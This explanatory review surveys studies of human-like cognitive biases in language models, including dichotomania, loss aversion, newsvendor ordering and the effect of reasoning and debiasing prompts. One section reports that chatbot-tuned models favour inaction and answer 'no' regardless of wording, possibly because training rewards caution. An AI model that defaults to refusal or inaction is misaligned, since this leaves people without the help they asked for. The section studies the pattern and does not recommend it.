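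Treating the threshold for statistical significance as a dividing line between an effect and no effect is sometimes called dichotomania. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested twelve models for it in August and September 2024, asking each question 100 times. One question was which drug would give a new patient a better chance of recovery, with "it cannot be determined" among the options. Another was which drug to recommend to doctors. McShane and colleagues count Drug A as correct in both, whatever the p-value. The table shows how many times each model chose Drug A, based on the paper's counts.

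| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.049 | Advice, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 4 | 100 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75 | 23 | 71 | 25 |
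| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | 93 | 100 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the prediction question, nine of the twelve models changed their answers sharply at a p-value of 0.05. One trial never settles the matter, but that is equally true at 0.049, so it doesn't justify switching to "it cannot be determined" at 0.05. On the advice question, six models became much less likely to recommend Drug A above the threshold. This is even harder to defend, because a doctor has to prescribe something and Drug A is the better bet on both sides of the threshold.

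McShane and Gal had found the same two patterns in academic researchers, who relied on the threshold and did better when giving advice than when making predictions. It is hard to say whether the models' bias is larger, because the earlier studies of people used p-values such as 0.025 and 0.075 and so don't show how researchers respond to a change as small as 0.002.

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and oldest of the Claude models, was the only one to pass both questions at every p-value reported. But Drug A was always Option A, so a model that tended to pick the first option would also have looked rational.

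A third question needed no statistical inference. Patients in one group lived for an average of 8.2 months and those in another for 7.5, and the model had to choose the statement that best summarised the results. When the statements weren't explicitly limited to the people in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 100 times at p = 0.049 and never at p = 0.051. This question also produced reversals. When the statements were explicitly limited, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered correctly 59 times at p = 0.099, just below another common threshold, and 100 times at p = 0.101, just above it.

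McShane and colleagues added a warning that they expected to help, a principle from the American Statistical Association that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. GPT-4o mini, which had hardly reacted to the 0.05 threshold on the prediction question, then dropped from 100 correct answers at p = 0.049 to 13 at p = 0.051. The researchers suggest that mentioning thresholds led the model to give them more weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped choosing Drug A, even at p = 0.01. Its answers were at least consistent, and it may have read the principle as a reason not to draw any conclusion from a p-value.

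OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model released in January 2025, did no better and also changed its answers at the 0.05 p-value threshold on both drug questions. When the researchers left out the p-value, GPT-4o still objected in some replies that the study didn't say whether the difference was statistically significant.

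## Where the human-like answers come from

The simplest explanation for human-like answers is that models learn to predict text written by people who make the same errors. For example, the research papers that models learn from often treat p = 0.05 as a dividing line. Learning from human text explains a good deal, but fine-tuning also matters, and at least one human-like error is hard to find in the training text.

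### What prediction rewards

In pretraining, a model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Suppose that 80% of comparable passages continue with the human-like answer and 20% with the rational one. If the model gives the human-like answer a probability of p, its average loss, known as cross-entropy, is

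L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.8 ÷ p + 0.2 ÷ (1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns 50% probability to each answer and 3.69 for one that assigns 99% to the rational answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards the mix of answers in the text, whether or not those answers are correct.

A model that matches this mix exactly can still look more biased than people. If it gives the human-like answer 80% of the time at temperature 1, it will give it 94% of the time at 0.5, the setting in Bini and colleagues' experiment, and every time at 0.

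The prediction also depends on which passages are comparable. People who write about a famous fallacy usually do so to explain it, so a passage that quotes the Linda problem tends to go on to the conjunction rule. An ordinary character sketch contains no such correction. Suppose that explanatory passages end with the human-like answer 5% of the time and other passages 80% of the time. If the prompt clearly resembles one kind, the best prediction is 5% or 80%. If the model can't tell, and 70% of such passages are explanatory, the best prediction is

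0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 27.5%

This would explain why GPT-4 mostly solved the Linda problem while GPT-4 Turbo failed most of the new conjunction problems that Jiang and colleagues wrote. It might also explain part of the split between belief and preference questions. A textbook that discusses the hospital question gives the right answer and so teaches the model that the usual one is wrong, but one that discusses Ellsberg's urns is more likely to report what most people choose, and perhaps to defend that choice. Nobody seems to have checked this by counting such passages.

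If cognitive biases come from ordinary language, developers will find them hard to filter out. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes this point by contrasting them with social biases, which developers can reduce by balancing a dataset. Cognitive biases are pervasive in language, and someone has to decide what should replace them.

### Copying behaviour described in the prompt

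Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy human choices. They ran 100 separate sessions per condition with each of two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both since replaced by newer models. They put all the texts in the prompt and did not train any model, so their results are only indirect evidence about what models learn in training.

Their first study is about a country with two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. The researchers told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas and so on, or the reverse. The models then chose between a fixed amount of one currency and a lottery paying either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, which is worth 10 either way. When the fixed amount was also 10, the models followed the human preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the fixed amount in the favoured currency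 but not in the other. When it was only 5, they still did so in 17% of sessions, giving up half the value. Some favouritism could be sensible, because people might have an unstated reason for preferring one currency.

The second study removed that excuse by swapping the amounts, so that people now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Let v be the value of a Tenit in Tanas. The choices in the two studies imply different things about it:

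- Study 1: 11v > 12, so v is more than 1.09 and people overvalue Tenits.
- Study 2: 12v > 11, so v is more than 0.92, which is true if the currencies are worth the same.

The models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. In every session the researchers reviewed, GPT-4o's explanation treated the choice of the larger amount as a preference for the currency.

The choices themselves are uninformative, but the prompt begins by stating that "people tend to treat them differently" and introduces the choices with the word "specifically". A reader who trusts that opening will take the choices as a clumsy illustration of a real preference, so a fairer test would leave the opening out.

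In the third study, the models read about an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss. Winning always paid $6, and losing cost between $2 and $7. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Researchers can estimate this weight, λ (lambda), from the point at which someone stops accepting. A person who risks $4 but not $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint, 1.35.

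When most of the participants in the story were loss averse, GPT-4o's average λ was 1.26 for a sample of 10,583 people and 1.22 for a sample of 43. When most of them readily accepted losses, it was 1.07 for both. Qwen's λ fell further, from 1.74 to about 0.94, and the sample size again made almost no difference.

Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as shallow copying, because a small sample may not represent the population. But 43 people still provide some evidence, so a careful reader would trust the small experiment somewhat less rather than ignore it. In the loss-averse story, 75% refused to risk $6 to win $6, which is 3.3 standard errors from an even split. The 60% who refused to risk $5 are only 1.3 standard errors away.

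In the last study, the models read the abstract of one of three real meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, and then made choices about a similar set of coin tosses. People's average λ was estimated at 1.96 in one meta-analysis, 1.31 in another and 1.07 in the third, which Yechiam co-wrote. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. With the full papers in the prompt, the figures were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen read only the abstracts, and its λ varied much less, from 1.17 to 1.05.

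These papers describe loss aversion as a bias, so Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, they had told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". That information was about how people weigh losses, so a model that answered like those people was arguably following instructions.

The control condition is also evidence against the prophecy explanation. With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ was only 1.09. Its training text almost certainly included many statements that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. If reading them in training were enough to produce the bias, GPT-4o should have been strongly loss averse even without the paper.

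### Before and after fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to test the same model before and after fine-tuning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, did this for three biases. The certainty effect involves two choices between lotteries:

- a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000
- an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain

Both chances in the second pair are four times those in the first, so a consistent chooser prefers the same prize in both pairs. People tend to switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than another makes that other option more popular.

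Each score is the difference between two conditions in how often the model picked the relevant answer, with 1 the strongest human-like bias and 0 no bias. The table gives a selection:

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy effect, cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretraining only | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Plus instructions | 0.24 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
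| DaVinci-003 | Plus human feedback | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Pretraining only | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Plus instructions | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | Pretraining only | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Plus instructions | 0.29 | 0.31 | −0.03 |

Most of the biases grew with fine-tuning, but a bias score near zero doesn't show that a pretrained model was rational. In the decoy test, DaVinci almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. A model that ignores the content of a question can't show a bias that depends on that content. On the belief-bias questions, the GPT models became both more accurate and more biased, as you would expect if they were starting to understand the questions.

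When the prompt included a few unrelated example questions to show the format, the pretrained version of Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's 0.29. Mistral therefore had the tendency before fine-tuning, but it appeared only with a suitable prompt. The other pretrained models stayed close to zero with such examples, so this result doesn't show whether they also had the tendency before fine-tuning.

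Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, then asked whether the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data affects a model's biases more. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each pairing three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' management tests.

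Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by fine-tuning data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

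Pretraining scored highest in this comparison, but 0.104 is still low. The paper's ratios of between-group to within-group variation imply that pretraining accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in bias scores, the fine-tuning data for about an eighth, and even random groups for about a tenth. Much of the rest must come from random seeds and how each model responds to each dataset. When the researchers changed only the seed, some biases went from near zero to substantial.

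The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of human-written text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training data, and any of these differences could have produced their different biases.

The two studies' findings are compatible because the earlier one compares fine-tuning with no fine-tuning, while the later one compares two fine-tuning datasets. It may be that training a model to follow instructions brings out its biases with either dataset, and that the pretrained model largely determines which biases appear. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* offers preliminary evidence that another bias can appear without fine-tuning. Models with this bias tend to favour options that did well compared with their alternatives, even if another option pays more.

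### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

Fine-tuning seems to matter more for moral questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good.

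The same pull towards inaction appeared in questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

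Cheung and colleagues replicated the omission bias with 474 new participants and also found a bias that people don't share. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model might advise against leaving a meeting to help a roommate, and also against staying in the meeting. In a third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit, switching between "yes" and "no" wordings changed people's decisions by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' decisions by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

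To find the source, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that only the chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The other two were the pretrained version and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments.

Comparing against Centaur gives stronger evidence than comparing against the pretrained model alone. A pretrained model might show no bias because it answers erratically, but Centaur was trained to answer exactly this sort of question. The problem therefore seems to be what chatbot training rewards, rather than fine-tuning in general. This is consistent with the cross-tuning results, because Tulu-2 and Flan both train a model to be a useful assistant, whereas Centaur learned to imitate participants.

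The bias towards "no" is also hard to explain as copying, since people barely show it. A plausible alternative explanation is that developers and raters reward caution, and that "no" often sounds cautious. Cheung and colleagues didn't test this, and one family of models is a narrow basis for a general claim.

### Human ratings and scale

The two untested conjectures of Bini and colleagues were that human feedback is partly responsible for human-like preferences, and scale for better beliefs.

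The standard method of learning from human feedback could certainly strengthen a preference. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 80% of raters prefer the cautious answer, its score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Further training then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

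new odds of the cautious answer = old odds × 4^(1/β)

If the model starts at 50:50 and β = 1, it ends up giving the cautious answer 80% of the time, like the raters. With β = 0.5 it does so 94% of the time, and with β = 0.1 the odds are about a million to one in its favour. This kind of training can therefore turn a majority view into a nearly fixed answer, whereas prediction reproduces the share of people who hold that view. That would help explain why the large models in Bini and colleagues' experiment so often gave the same answer 100 times.

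The certainty effect is stronger in DaVinci-003 than in DaVinci-002, which supports the conjecture, although OpenAI has not published everything that changed between the two models. Flan-T5 is evidence that ratings are not the only cause, because it became more biased after training only on example answers.

Training on problems with checkable answers is a strong alternative to the conjecture about scale. Itzhak and colleagues note that GPT-4, which was more accurate and less prone to belief bias than earlier GPT models, was trained on sets of mathematics problems. A program can reward the right answer to a probability question, but there is no right answer to whether someone should accept a fair bet. This kind of training could therefore improve a model's beliefs without changing its preferences, even if its size stays the same. Such training has become much more important since the models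 in Bini and colleagues' study came out. Outsiders can't compare the leading closed models of late 2026 before and after it, because the pretrained versions are not public.

### Looking for the source of the coin sequences

Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched for coin sequences in training text from which models could have copied the human error of switching too often between heads and tails, and found few. They found none with ten or more tosses in 500,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, or in another 500,000 from Wikipedia. A sample of 115,000 documents from a statistics forum contained 13, with 161 tosses in total. Most other strings of the letters H and T came from computer code, where an H usually followed an H, the opposite of the models' habit.

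The search makes memorised examples an unlikely source but doesn't rule them out. Finding none in 500,000 documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about six per million. C4 has about 365 million documents, so it could still contain up to about 2,200 coin sequences. The researchers also searched for letters, so they would have missed sequences written in words.

Their other tests support the same conclusion. They gave each of five models the first four or ten tosses of a sequence it had produced earlier and asked it to continue. A model that had memorised the sequence would have reproduced the rest, but the new tosses matched the old ones only about half the time. In every model except GPT-3.5, the new tosses switched between heads and tails about as often as those in the prompt.

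Llama 3.1 sometimes writes two tosses, such as HT, as a single token. Blocking those tokens left its switching rate almost unchanged, so the way the model divides text into tokens does not explain that rate either.

The habit also appeared in all eight descriptions of a random process that the researchers tried, including random walks and strings of binary digits. It was strongest when models assigned patients to treatment or control groups. Yet in the clinical text that the researchers searched, sequences of these assignments switched only 33% of the time. The models seem to have learned a general idea of what randomness looks like. They could have learned it from human writing that contains no sequences to copy, such as stories and explanations in which "random" means "well mixed".

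Van Koevering and Kleinberg also examined the internal activity of small open models, which process text in a series of layers. Simple classifiers could predict the next toss from the first layer, but the prediction became visible in the model's output vocabulary only in about the last quarter of the layers. The researchers conclude that the models encode the bias early but express it late. However, the classifiers may have succeeded at the first layer just by detecting the last toss. If a model nearly always switches, that is enough to predict the next toss, whether or not the model has begun to choose it.

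### Biased messages from users

Another test of copying is to have a user reason badly in front of the model. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* covers nine biases in the user's message, nine in the model's answers and every combination of the two, a total of 24,300 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered Malberg and colleagues' paired questions with no earlier message, after a neutral message and after a biased one. Comparing the three separates the effect of having any message from the effect of its content:

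total effect = (neutral − none) + (biased − neutral)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the bias was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. The total effect of a biased message is therefore 0.051, which is the 0.086 increase from adding a neutral message minus the 0.035 reduction from making it biased. A neutral message increased the measured bias in seven of the eight models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku. Making the message biased significantly reduced the effect in five models.

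There was also no sign that models picked up the particular bias a user showed. For example, a message showing loss aversion did not make the model more loss averse than a message showing some other bias did. This seems to conflict with Yechiam and Tarabeih's results, where models readily adopted the behaviour they read about.

The scoring can explain the difference. The same message comes before both the control question and the altered one, and the score depends on the gap between the two answers. If a user's enthusiasm for a project raises the model's two budget answers from 30% and 50% to 50% and 70%, the model has copied the user's attitude, but the gap is still 20 points. The study can show whether a message makes a model more sensitive to irrelevant details, but it can miss a model that adopts the user's view in both answers.

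Like Malberg and colleagues' overall measure, the score does not account for direction, so the increase after a neutral message may mean only that longer conversations make a model's answers less stable.

### What a model's errors imply about people

Language models calculate with probabilities, and some of them commit the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. Psychologists have often taken these errors in people as evidence that the mind doesn't handle uncertainty by calculating with probabilities, but the errors may be weaker evidence for this than they seemed.

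Suppose you thought that a mind that doesn't use probabilities would commit the conjunction fallacy 80% of the time, and one that does would commit it 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing someone commit the fallacy would multiply the odds against a probabilistic mind by 16. If results from language models led you to raise the 5% to 40%, the same observation would only double the odds.

A bolder version of the argument is that the errors are by-products of good reasoning under limited time and information. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* defends the related view that people's mental shortcuts work in many, but not all, circumstances.

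Models may have learned these errors from people, in which case their answers provide no independent evidence. GPT-4's good results in difficult exams don't rule this out, because a good predictor of text doesn't simply imitate the average internet user. It uses the context to infer what sort of text it is continuing, and exam questions tend to come with expert answers. The same model can therefore solve an exam question like an expert and judge an unfamiliar character sketch as most people would.

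A more serious problem is that "probabilistic" has two meanings here. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, and these always sum to 100%, but that doesn't give it consistent probabilities for facts about Linda. A program that answered the Linda question by picking "feminist bank teller" with a probability of 85% and "bank teller" with a probability of 15% would work entirely with probabilities and commit the fallacy most of the time. Its answers would be no evidence of whether a mind that reasons about Linda with probabilities would do so.

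OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, but that later fine-tuning worsened its calibration. The chatbot's overconfidence may therefore come from its training as an assistant, in which case we can learn little from it about how probabilistic reasoning goes wrong.

The bolder version also has to explain why GPT-5, a newer model, made far fewer conjunction errors than people did in the election forecasts. If the fallacy were a by-product of reasoning well, better reasoners should not avoid it so easily, unless they have resources that people lack. GPT-5 may have had such a resource, because it could look back at its recent answers.

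## Whether longer reasoning or better instructions reduce the biases

Dual-process theory in psychology divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. In this theory, biases such as anchoring come from fast thinking, and deliberate thinking can override them. The steps that a reasoning model writes out resemble deliberate thinking, so if the comparison holds, longer reasoning should reduce a model's biases. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which more reasoning did reduce biases, but also others in which models still made systematic errors at high reasoning settings.

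### Thirty decisions with more and less reasoning

Kraishan tested the prediction on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' question pairs, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (continuing with a failing project because of what has already been invested in it).

Kraishan tested seven models from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with and without its reasoning mode, which counts as two models, and GPT-5.1 ran with reasoning on and off. Reasoning can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with their non-reasoning siblings, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 Instruct. The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Each of the 65 prompts ran ten times in each of 19 combinations of model and limit, for a total of 12,350 calls.

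A limit doesn't show how much reasoning a model did, so Kraishan recorded the tokens it used. The table gives the average per call:

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude clearly reasoned more when the limit was higher. GPT-5.1 reasoned the same small amount at all three positive limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limit and reasoned at length even when it was zero, so Kraishan excluded their zero-limit runs from the analysis.

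Kraishan scored bias as the shift between the control and altered answers, as a share of the scale, and ignored the sign when comparing how biased the models were. The reasoning models scored slightly higher than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four families, by 0.015 to 0.056. The average difference was +0.031 (p = .157), with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Since the non-reasoning models scored around 0.25, even a 5% reduction in bias would fall outside this interval. No single model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens.

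The score could hide some benefit, though. Ignoring the sign turns random variation into apparent bias. Suppose an unbiased model's answers to an 11-option question have a standard deviation of one option. The difference between two averages of ten answers then has a standard error of

√(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45 options

The average size of that difference is about 0.36 options, which gives a score of 0.036. This is larger than the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning models, so a modest increase in variability could offset a real reduction in bias.

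Kraishan suggests that the models' answers to the loss-aversion pairs are what you would expect from someone who simply maximises average winnings. If so, a score of zero is not the rational result on those pairs, and a model that reasoned its way to the highest average winnings would look more biased.

### Only anchoring went in the human direction

This table includes the sign, so positive scores are human-like. The p-values allow for the six tests.

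| Bias | Average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | .037 |
| Availability | −0.04 | .256 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | .197 |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | .227 |
| Framing | −0.34 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | .256 |

The anchoring effect was positive in all seven models and moved the average answer by about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. The effects of framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven. Only the anchoring and framing effects were statistically significant.

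Loss aversion has the largest average but isn't significant, because its five pairs gave very different results. Even complete agreement among five pairs proves little. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way with a probability of

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

Agreement among seven models doesn't solve this problem, because they all answered the same five pairs.

The framing result conflicts with Malberg and colleagues' average of +0.41. Kraishan tested newer models, but the scoring may also be responsible. The general version of the older score measures how far each answer is from a reference option. Kraishan took the direction parameter k from the benchmark but left out the reference. Suppose the reference is 10%, k is 1, and a model's answer moves from 60% to 30%:

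- Malberg and colleagues' score: (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = +0.6
- Kraishan's score: (4 − 7) ÷ 10 = −0.3

The same pair of answers would count as human-like in one study and reversed in the other. This would affect every model alike, so it could also explain why all seven models agree. Scoring one of the older models with Kraishan's formula would show whether this happened. The problem does not affect the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because that comparison ignores the sign.

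Tak and colleagues got a more favourable result for reasoning, with models violating fewer of the axioms of rational choice when reasoning was switched on. The two findings are compatible, because a model that calculates the average payoff of every option and picks the highest will choose consistently, but deciding what share of a marketing budget to spend on a phone package involves no such calculation.

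### The newsvendor problem

The newsvendor problem is a business decision that does have a calculable answer. A seller has to order stock before knowing the demand, and anything left over is worthless. Suppose each unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. One more unit earns 9 francs if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't. If F(q) is the probability that demand is at most q, the seller should keep adding units until

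9 × (1 − F(q)) = 3 × F(q)

This gives F(q) = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, so the best order is about 225. If each unit costs 9 francs instead, F(q) is 0.25 and the best order is about 75. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150, so they order too little when the goods are cheap and too much when they are expensive.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each model played 15 rounds at a time and received its results after every round. The figures for people come from an experiment Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon published in 2000. The profit columns give the average profit per round from always ordering the amount listed.

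| | Order at cost 3 | Profit | Order at cost 9 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 980 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −60 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 896 | 158 | −24 |

With expensive goods, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many and people 59, so its error was 70% larger. All three models ordered so many that they would lose money on average, while people's average order would still make a profit. With cheap goods, GPT-4 was slightly closer to the best order than people were. Caution could explain ordering too few cheap units but not too many expensive ones.

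Zhi Chen, one of the researchers, says in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that GPT-4 would calculate the best order and then reason its way to a different one. In one example, GPT-4 had the formula and reported a result of 225, but ordered 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. With cheap goods, that change would lower the average profit by only about 5 francs, from 1,017 to 1,012. However, Liu and colleagues place the example in the version with expensive goods, where the correct answer is 75. If that is right, GPT-4 had miscalculated, and reducing the order to 210 brought it closer to the correct answer.

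Liu and colleagues also report average orders with the formula in the prompt, for a version in which demand runs from 901 to 1,200:

| | Order at cost 3 | Order at cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 1,125 | 975 |
| GPT-4 | 1,112 | 980 |
| GPT-4o | 1,126 | 976 |
| Llama 8B | 1,002 | 1,001 |

The best orders are again about 75 units either side of average demand, so the errors are comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4's errors were 13 and 5 units, compared with 43 and 100 before. The demand range also changed, so the formula may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the paper's claim that the biases persist even with the formula fits Llama's results much better than those of the two GPT models.

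The researchers describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 does worse than GPT-4o because it overthinks. But none of the three models is a reasoning model, and comparing different models doesn't show how longer reasoning affects any one of them. GPT-4o's orders were also far from the best without the formula.

A closer test comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, who added a prompt designed to imitate slow, deliberate thinking. They measured how strongly average demand, μ, pulled a model's order q away from the best order q*:

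q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

An α of 0 means the model chose the best order, and an α of 1 means it ordered the average demand. The prompt reduced α for Qwen2.5-72B from 0.70 to 0.255. In the problem with a best order of 225, this would raise the order from about 173 to 206.

The two studies reached opposite conclusions about demand chasing, which means moving an order towards the latest demand. Liu and colleagues found much more of it in models than in people. After the largest misses, the models moved towards the latest demand 69–100% of the time, compared with 17–38% for people, who usually kept their order unchanged. But a seller who picked a new order at random every round would also move towards the latest demand more than half the time after a large miss, because an order far from demand leaves more room to move towards it than away. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the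 correlation between each order and the previous round's demand, and found less demand chasing in models than in people.

According to Chen, newer models still show biases in the newsvendor problem, though not always for the same reasons. The CUHK Business School article gives no figures for these models.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues tested a simple remedy, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across their twelve models, this increased the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was only weakly significant. Asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor reduced the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on belief questions.

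The rational-investor sentence also made models describe their reasoning as analytical 11.4 points more often. Bini and colleagues treat this as part of why the answers improved. However, the answer format put this description after the choice, so it could not have influenced the choice unless a model had reasoned beforehand.

They also tested two longer instructions on the three lottery questions, adding each to the rational-investor sentence. One told the model to list every possible level of wealth, calculate the utility of each, and add up the utilities weighted by their probabilities. It didn't help. If the models kept to the usual format, they had to choose before writing any of these steps, which would make the procedure useless.

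The other instruction was a summary of prospect theory, followed by a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes. This reduced rational answers by about 29 points and increased human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause, but the summary's content may matter more than its length, because it describes in detail how people choose but includes no worked example of a correct choice. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment, GPT-4o also became more loss averse after reading about loss aversion, although it was instructed to use only what it had read.

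Naming a bias in the prompt sometimes backfires, but it more than doubled GPT-4's score in Zhong and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. However, each prompt concerned only one bias, and each question had a correct option.

Kraishan tried a narrower instruction on the five anchoring pairs, telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five pairs, which no increase in reasoning had achieved, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = .057). The reduction was also small. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the average anchoring effect was originally about 16 percentage points, and it fell by 1.5 points, or about 9%.

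### Warnings and changes to internal activity

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different warning for each of four groups of biases. It ran GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B at temperature 0 on questions from existing datasets.

| Type of bias | Example question | Added instruction | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | How likely is a project to fail, given that a rival's recently did? | Think carefully and use only objective facts | −4.4 |
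| Presentation | Which of two AI answers is better? | Ignore the order, which is random | −1.1 |
| Social | Which of two friends was rude, when the text doesn't say? | Avoid stereotypes and say "unknown" if unsure | +5.9 |
| Answer position | Will living standards rise, stay the same or fall? | The options are in random order | +40.5 |

For the first three groups the score is accuracy. For answer position it is

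1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is how often the model picks the first option. Before the instruction, p was about 78%, so the score was 0.44.

Some or all of the 40.5-point improvement could come from shuffling the options, which Huang and colleagues did when they added the note. Suppose a model favours "get better" because of its meaning, and that option originally comes first. Shuffling would then make the model pick the first option less often, even if the note had no effect. A fair test would shuffle the options both with and without the note.

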